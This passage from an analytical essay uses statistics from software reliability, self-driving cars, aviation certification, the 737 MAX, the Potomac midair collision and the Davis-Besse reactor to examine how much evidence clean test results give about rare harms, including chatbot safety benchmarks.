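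Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the main kinds of outside knowledge in 1993 and found that each could justify only limited confidence. A good record with similar products raises confidence slowly. If an observer knows only that a company's last n products all met a standard, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92 per cent after ten successes. Even this assumes that the new product is similar enough to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

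Mechanical engineers can also test a part by overloading it. A beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one, because materials respond to stress fairly smoothly. Software often fails on a particular combination of inputs that is no more stressful than any other, so it may have no equivalent test. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of faults, but proofs sometimes contain errors, and a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not claims thousands of times stronger.

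By 2011 they put more weight on evidence that a program contains no relevant fault. If engineers have good grounds to be 99 per cent sure of this, the chance that the program will ever fail is at most 1 per cent. No feasible amount of testing could support such a claim. The claim is most plausible for small, simple programs that do one job. A language model is very far from that, and nobody has defined "does not isolate its users" precisely enough to start a proof.

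Designers can also reduce how reliable the software needs to be, by adding a simpler, separate safety mechanism or by limiting the damage a failure can do. This may be the most useful option for AI developers, at least for harms that a separate mechanism can detect. Otherwise, Littlewood and Strigini argue, those responsible should openly set a less demanding requirement and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the evidence can support.

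### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur applies this arithmetic to the benchmarks that AI developers use. The calculation compares a model with an unacceptable harm rate, p, with a model whose rate is half as high. If n tests find no harm, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent, a clean run on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and a manager who began with a 10 per cent probability that the model was unacceptable should lower it to 0.8 per cent. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 7.9 per cent. The fall is small partly because the ratio compares the unacceptable rate with half that rate, and the two are hard to tell apart. Even if the alternative were a model that never did harm, the probability would fall only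 to 6.2 per cent.

The number of prompts a developer needs rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Kaur's figures show how quickly it gets out of hand:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of harm | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
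| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates are largely unmeasured. If a danger might be that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

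The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer who can generate and grade ten million prompts automatically could lower the boundary a hundredfold. But ten million prompts written by a model may be variations on a few thousand ideas. When tests are this easy to run, the doubt is about their quality rather than their number, as with the simulations that Littlewood and Strigini discussed.

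A better test can provide more evidence of safety than a longer one. Kaur gives the illustrative example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

When a harm is rare, one confirmed case provides more evidence than a long clean record. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would. The two provide equal evidence at a rate of about 1 in 750, and at 1 in 100,000 the single harmful answer provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean run.

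Kaur also audited eight published evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 test items. If a developer's new model halved a harm rate of 1 per cent, the suites would have between a 15 and a 59 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, with AdvBench at 23 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is easier. Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1 per cent harm rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing with no harmful responses. For a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, the same test would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains.

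The audit measures only whether the suites are big enough. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts to see whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The finding that published benchmarks are big enough to test for common harms but not rare ones still holds, but the exact percentages depend on Kaur's assumptions.

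### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write prompts in families, with many rewordings of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from about 0.6 to about 2 per cent. Kaur notes that using the corrected number this way is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean run less informative.

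Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows how a reader can lose track of what counts as a trial. The company tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. A similar problem arises in red teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

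Kaur's boundary also assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will record a higher rate of harm, which may move a category above the boundary and make it measurable with a few thousand prompts. The developer then has to show that the rate of borderline answers rises and falls with the rate of seriously harmful ones.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to treating software runs as independent trials. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs, which works perfectly until then and is certain to fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would miss any fault that takes two hours to appear.

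Littlewood and Strigini had already answered earlier critics of probabilistic measures in their 2011 retrospective. They argued that some uncertainty about whether a system will fail is unavoidable, and that probability is the natural way to express it. Probability is still useful, but the examples show that the calculation is valid only if the test covers the conditions that cause failures. A personalised assistant's memory is the kind of accumulated state that Daniels and Tudor worry about.

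### What self-driving cars have shown so far

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a car maker would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

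By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate. The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82 per cent. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

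There were about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Three is a small number, but if the human figure is right, it is consistent only with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

Deaths are much harder to assess. Waymo's comparison combines them with serious injuries, so the 95 per cent figure is not for deaths alone. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would barely show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. A single death would raise the distance needed to show this to about 435 million miles, and showing that the cars halve the death rate would take 550 million miles with no deaths. The sharp fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this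 assumes that deaths and serious crashes have similar causes, which the mileage alone does not establish.

The average can also hide differences between kinds of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures apply only where the cars have driven. The cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways.

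Waymo can make these comparisons because crashes are easy to detect and count. Federal rules require the company to report them, the cars' sensors record them, and researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. A chatbot company has no comparable counts for isolation.

### When the use or the model changes

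A clean record applies to the conditions in which the developer collected it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in flight conditions from the earlier Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on its software's behaviour.

A small gap between tests and real use can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's conversations are very long and the developer tests only short ones. If 1,000 tests find no harm, the upper bound for short conversations is 0.3 per cent, but every long conversation could still be harmful. The upper bound for all conversations is about 1.3 per cent, or 1.3 million harmful conversations a week if there are 100 million conversations a week. Another million tests of short conversations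 would only lower that bound to about 1 per cent. Testing a random sample of real conversations closes the gap until people start using the chatbot for something new.

Updates also weaken the record because they change the system. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software unless the developer can explain why the earlier results still apply. Waymo accumulated its total over several years, almost certainly with many versions of its driving software, so using that total as evidence about the current version assumes that the changes did not make the cars worse.

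A fix for one fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a system. In some large systems, engineers eventually reached a point where the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The risk is harder to judge for a language model, because retraining it to change one behaviour can unintentionally change others.

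The count does not have to go all the way back to zero, because a company can use its record with earlier updates. If 20 updates in a row have not introduced a particular harm, and the company knows nothing else, the formula for similar products puts the chance that the next one will at 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. Millions of clean conversations with the old version cannot reduce that figure, because they do not test what the update changed. To get the odds down to the 1 to 100 in Kaur's release rule, the new version would have to pass a test that had at least a 79 per cent chance of catching the harm if it were present.

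## How does aviation deal with failures too rare to observe?

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that fatal failures will be extremely rare. Test flights cannot show this, because demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take more than 100,000 years of flying. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures should combine to cause a crash.

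In the United States, large airliners have to satisfy section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. The FAA's current guidance on complying with the rule is *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and class every failure by its effect. Failures with more severe effects have to be rarer.

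| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Very large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
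| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde in the 1960s rather than measuring it. They assumed that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That set a limit for system faults of one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a target of one in a billion. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each could meet its target and the total could still be one in a million, ten times the limit.

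The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns manufacturers not to rely on the figure alone. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability at one in a billion does not satisfy the rule.

### How engineers reach one in a billion

The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. Engineers have to assume that any one part may fail on any flight, and show that the aircraft would survive. This protects passengers when the estimated probability of a failure is wrong.

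Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can support that figure by running 100 pumps for about four months without a failure. If two such pumps fail independently, both would fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights, a rate that no test could show directly.

As with programs that vote, the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers therefore look for anything that could disable both pumps at once, such as a burst tyre, a fire, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each.

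Aviation safety analysis treats failures that nobody notices as a special case. Suppose the second pump is a backup that can fail silently, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. On average it will be out of order 0.5 per cent of the time, so the main pump will fail with no working backup about once in 20 million hours. That is 50 times too often for a catastrophic failure. Mechanics would have to check the backup every 20 hours to bring the rate down to once in a billion hours.

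The FAA calls failures that go unnoticed when they occur latent failures. It tells manufacturers to eliminate the dangerous ones where practical, usually by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Otherwise, manufacturers must limit the time between confirmations that the part is working. If nobody has checked a backup, its lack of recorded faults doesn't count as evidence that it works.

### Does a careful process justify the number for software?

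Software has no wear rate to measure. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because engineers cannot work out every state the system could be in. Manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178.

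Engineers disagree about whether following such a standard can justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that it can when combined with testing. They start from a level of confidence, perhaps 95 per cent after thorough work, that the program has no relevant faults. Someone that confident who sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failing can expect it to run for another 10,000 without failing. Without that prior confidence, the same 1,000 hours would support only an even chance of another 1,000.

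A new airliner also does not need evidence from a billion flight hours on its first day. If the few aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure may be enough, and experience from that year then helps justify the next. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this step-by-step method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He also notes that the earliest users face the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the early users, but consider the risk acceptable if the initial confidence is well founded.

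Much therefore depends on the 95 per cent, which is a judgement about how well the process works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that such evidence could be relied on so heavily. The best reply is aviation's safety record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Engineers verify this mostly through code review, automated analysis and testing.

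That record is impressive, but it does not show how much the standard contributed, because the same aircraft have backup systems and the industry investigates and fixes faults as they appear. The record also covers only software that fails to meet its specification, and software that meets its specification can still crash an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to the stage at which engineers decide whether the safety requirements cover the hazards.

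Bloomfield and Rushby do not think the argument carries over to machine learning at present. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples, and they cannot understand its workings well enough to be confident that it has no relevant faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding such a model with simpler systems that engineers can check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions these pushed the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

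Boeing classed MCAS activating when it should not as a "major" failure in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The rule allows a single fault to cause a major failure. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule would have forbidden a design in which one bad sensor could cause it.

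Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, pull the nose back up with the ordinary controls and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a false reading from that sensor also triggered the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore faced a much simpler problem than the pilots who later encountered the fault in flight.

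The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew went through several automatic nose-down movements before the captain switched off the motor. When he switched it back on, the trouble returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, he told an engineer about warnings for airspeed, altitude and control feel. The NTSB does not mention any report from him about the stabiliser.

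On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

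The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that the methods for assessing human error in such systems were not "very satisfactory".

Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It acknowledged in May 2019 that the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, which most had not. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and left the correction for a later software update. A working alert would have pointed the Lion Air crews towards the faulty sensor, but it would also have added a warning to a cockpit that already had too many, so nobody can be sure that it would have prevented the crash.

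After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive on 7 November 2018 and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, as FlightGlobal reported. The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody fixed the fault, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). It assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, from fewer than 400 at the time, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. If each of the 4,800 flew 60,000 hours over 20 years, the one-in-a-billion target would allow about 0.3 accidents from this fault, roughly one-fiftieth of the number the FAA predicted.

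The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software. The predicted rate of one crash every two or three years was for a fleet that mostly had not yet been built, so the risk over a few months may have seemed small. On the same assumptions about hours and years, the prediction implied a chance of less than 2 per cent that the aircraft then in service would have another such crash in the following 14 weeks. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, which came at the end of those 14 weeks. The crash may have been very bad luck, but it is a good reason to suspect that the predicted rate was far too low.

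Meanwhile, the main protection was the November directive, which described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to follow the existing stabiliser procedure. It relied on pilots to respond correctly, as the original safety assessment had. A committee of experts later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method of estimating risk. The FAA declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

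The FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If pilots might not do so, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and decide whether to change the design. But the FAA still does not think anyone can put a probability on pilot error. If a warning seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may still assume in their analysis that pilots respond correctly.

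### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner flown by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The Army helicopter was above that maximum, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

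Records of earlier close encounters were plentiful. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compares what several organisations held on encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Record | Period | What it contained | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data on airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | The FAA and a data-sharing programme it runs with the industry |
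| Radar data on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | On average, 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | The FAA |
| Collision warnings in airliners | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 instructions to climb or descend | Each airline for its own flights, and the data-sharing programme |
| Confidential reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | The airlines and the data-sharing programme |
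| Compulsory reports by controllers | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | The Army |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near misses. Controllers often let a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner take responsibility for avoiding it, and the radar data do not show when they did so. This practice is a less convincing explanation for the 85 closest encounters, which happened about once every two weeks.

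The FAA's air traffic organisation had the most data. It used one of its radar systems mainly to study efficiency, and had never used it to count close encounters or helicopters flying above their permitted height. Another system automatically flagged risky encounters for staff to review, including 874 in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classed none of the 874 as a near collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls.

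The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that, after the accident, early and later counts of close encounters conflicted, and the NTSB set up a group to sort out the data. Without an agreed measure, nobody could tell how Washington compared with other airports or whether it was getting worse.

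The rate of automatic instructions to climb or descend did allow comparison, and it would have been reassuring. Airliners near Washington received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the equipment gives no such instructions below 900 feet, so the rate excluded conflicts at the height where the aircraft collided. Pilots that low receive only traffic warnings, which about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record.

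People at this airport had already identified the danger, though the pattern is easier to see in hindsight and the FAA holds data on a great many airports. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeated the advice in later years. The FAA did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". FAA rules required the agency to review the chart every year, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so.

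### What flight data and confidential reports can reveal

Flight-data monitoring is one of the two main ways airlines look for trouble before an accident. An airline downloads the recordings from its aircraft and searches them for departures from normal flying, such as an approach that is too fast. The search covers routine flights and does not depend on anyone noticing a problem or admitting a mistake. But it finds only what the aircraft records and somebody has chosen to look for, and it seldom shows why a pilot did something.

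The Army had no such programme for its helicopters. Defence department policy required one, but an Army official testified that requests for funding had failed. After the collision, the FAA analysed 13 months of radar data and found that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. The NTSB thought that if Army safety staff had been monitoring flight data, they would probably have discovered this and asked why it happened so often. It happened partly because the helicopters' altimeters had errors that were within the permitted range but too large for a route with so little room.

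Confidential reporting can supply the explanations that recordings lack. NASA has run the best-known American system since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, NASA removes their names, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish them. Reports about Washington described garbled radio calls, controllers doing two jobs at once, and uncertainty about where aircraft should be when landing on runway 33. In April 2024 an airline captain reported passing over a helicopter about 300 feet below without a warning from the controller, and suggested better separation along the river.

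Like complaints from chatbot users, these reports cover only what people notice and choose to report, so they cannot show how often something happens. A helicopter pilot may never learn that their aircraft set off a collision warning in an airliner. One helicopter operator found out after the accident that this had been happening and changed its procedures. Such discoveries also get harder with time. Analysts who reviewed 366 past automatic instructions to airliners could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123.

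The Army's pilots in the Washington brigade filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident, although military aircraft made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes around the airport. A reporting system that receives no reports on any subject probably isn't working, so the lack of reports about near collisions was no reason to think that none had occurred.

Pilots report more freely when they know their names will not get out, but this confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. Even the NTSB received only summaries of the airline pilots' reports. PSA could see pooled industry data three to six months late and had no access to the FAA's radar measurements. It had not identified an increased risk of collision with helicopters.

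### Different faults, different remedies

Boeing mistakenly relied on an untested assumption. Routine flight data could not have exposed the mistake before a sensor failed in service, because until then no crew had faced the full set of warnings. Boeing could have simulated the sensor failure with all its effects, or designed MCAS so that one faulty sensor could not activate it.

The Army's safety officers could not have learned about the encounters over the river from the reports they had. The NTSB recommended that the Army start monitoring flight data and ask its pilots why they did not file reports.

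The FAA had not read the record it already had, and more data would have done little good. The control tower's automatic conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. Researchers have estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance. The NTSB recommended an objective definition of close encounters, a public database of them, and prompt notice to everyone involved. Someone also needs the job of reading the results and the authority to move a helicopter route.

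In the formula for a clean result, a missing signal makes the detection probability zero. So does a record that nobody reads, even if the instruments work perfectly, because reading the results is part of the search. An untested assumption can do damage before the search begins, when engineers rely on it to conclude that a hazard needs little searching. The 737 MAX case differs from all three because FAA officials calculated the risk, knew the result and still let the aircraft fly. The failure was in that decision, and better monitoring would not have corrected it.

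Failing to analyze data already collected is often the easiest of these faults to correct. Analysts gave the NTSB the count of 15,214 encounters within weeks of the collision, using data collected before it. A chatbot company that has kept a year of conversations, with its users' permission, could likewise search them now for signs of isolation, while a company that kept none would have to start collecting and wait.

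## What happened when a nuclear plant put off an inspection?

In the autumn of 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide how long the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio could keep running before anyone checked the top of its reactor for cracks. Nobody could inspect the reactor without shutting it down, whereas the FAA could have counted close encounters near Washington at any time from data it already held. The NRC let the plant run for almost seven weeks past the date it had first set. The inspection then revealed a hole in the reactor vessel that nobody had been looking for.

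### A steel lid with 69 nozzles

Davis-Besse's fuel sits in a steel vessel full of water, which carries away the heat. The water is about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and stays liquid only because it is kept at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel's lid, called the head, is 18 feet across and weighs 80 tons. It has more than six inches of carbon steel, which is strong but corrodes, and a thin inner lining of stainless steel. If the head broke open, the water would escape, and unless emergency pumps replaced it, the fuel could melt.

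Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years in hot water. A crack running along a nozzle lets water leak out, but one running around it is more dangerous because the pressure could snap the nozzle and drive it out of the head.

The water also contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. When hot water leaks, it usually turns to steam and leaves dry white crystals that do the steel little harm. But if some of the acid stays wet, it becomes concentrated and corrodes carbon steel, at up to four inches a year in tests.

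Engineers knew about both problems long before 2001. The NRC's September 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces the concern to 1991, when a French plant found cracked nozzles. American reactor owners then studied the danger and reported that cracks running around a nozzle were improbable. They also argued that if leaking acid attacked the head, staff would see the deposits during routine inspections well before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed in November 1993, but it reserved judgement on cracks around nozzles and encouraged the owners to develop better ways to detect leaks.

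The 1993 judgement was that the head could corrode but that someone would notice in time. It therefore depended on how likely inspections were to detect corrosion, and the NRC did not independently check how well plants carried them out. The owners never installed the better leak detectors. Other countries were more cautious. France made operators remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the heads most likely to crack before finding any cracks in them.

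### The signs at Davis-Besse

Staff at Davis-Besse inspected the reactor vessel head through 18 openings, each about the size of a paperback, in the structure around it. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had for more than a decade put off a modification that would have given them a better view, mainly because of the cost. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) details other signs of a leak during that time. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

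| Sign | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of reactor water | The rate rose from 0.06 gallons a minute or less before mid-1998 to between 0.15 and 0.25 after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999 | The NRC did not pursue it, because its limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, having seldom needed to before | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
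| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and some held particles of rust | NRC inspectors called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust-coloured deposits on the head | FirstEnergy photographed them during refuelling in 2000 | Inspectors assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head, but it did not finish the job |

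FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit. A leak far below the limit could therefore corrode a reactor vessel, so meeting the limit was almost no evidence that the vessel was sound.

The plant's good reputation made matters worse. The NRC rated it a good performer throughout these years, and gave such plants fewer inspections and less discussion. In 2000 the NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes, because inspectors had rarely found time to use it. Officials who had overseen the plant told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". In fairness to the inspectors, a plant like this produces several hundred problem reports a month, and nobody had trained them to recognise rust on a filter as a possible sign of a hole in the reactor.

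### The case for waiting

In the spring of 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. Owners had called cracks of this kind improbable. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. Only two of these reactors, Davis-Besse and one due to shut down in mid-January, had no plan to meet the date.

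FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it had to shut the plant down for refuelling anyway. It argued that the head met the NRC's requirements and would go on meeting them, and submitted a risk calculation to support this.

Strong indirect evidence pointed to a leak. The same company had made six other reactors like Davis-Besse's, and all six had cracked, leaking nozzles. If the NRC had known nothing else, the formula for similar products would have given a 7 in 8 chance that the seventh was leaking. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that leaks were likely. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if staff found any.

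In September the NRC's staff judged that the plant failed to meet four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions, and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. In late November FirstEnergy offered to shut the plant down by 16 February as a compromise. Until then, it would run the reactor seven degrees cooler and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle came out. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing", and the assigned operator also had other duties.

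The NRC settled the matter at a meeting on 28 November. A senior manager asked the staff whether they could accept running the plant until 16 February, and three of them objected. The manager then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until then, and nobody did. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer.

Someone who knew nothing about the head's condition could honestly have answered no to both questions. A lack of evidence counts against running the plant under the first question but in favour of it under the second. One of the three objectors, a senior risk analyst, explained the apparent change of mind in a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). The analyst had agreed only that a nozzle was unlikely to come out before 16 February, not that there was no significant safety concern. The manager of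 the chatbot company would also get two noes by asking staff first whether they could vouch that the product isolates nobody, and then whether they believed it isolates people.

### What the inspection found

FirstEnergy shut the plant down in mid-February and found three cracked nozzles, about what the NRC's staff had predicted. In early March a crew was repairing one of the nozzles when it tipped, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found a cavity roughly the size of a pineapple beside the nozzle.

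The opening covered 20 to 30 square inches. Acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel and exposed the stainless steel lining, which was about 0.2 inches thick there. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. It had held back the reactor's pressure, probably for months, although it wasn't designed to.

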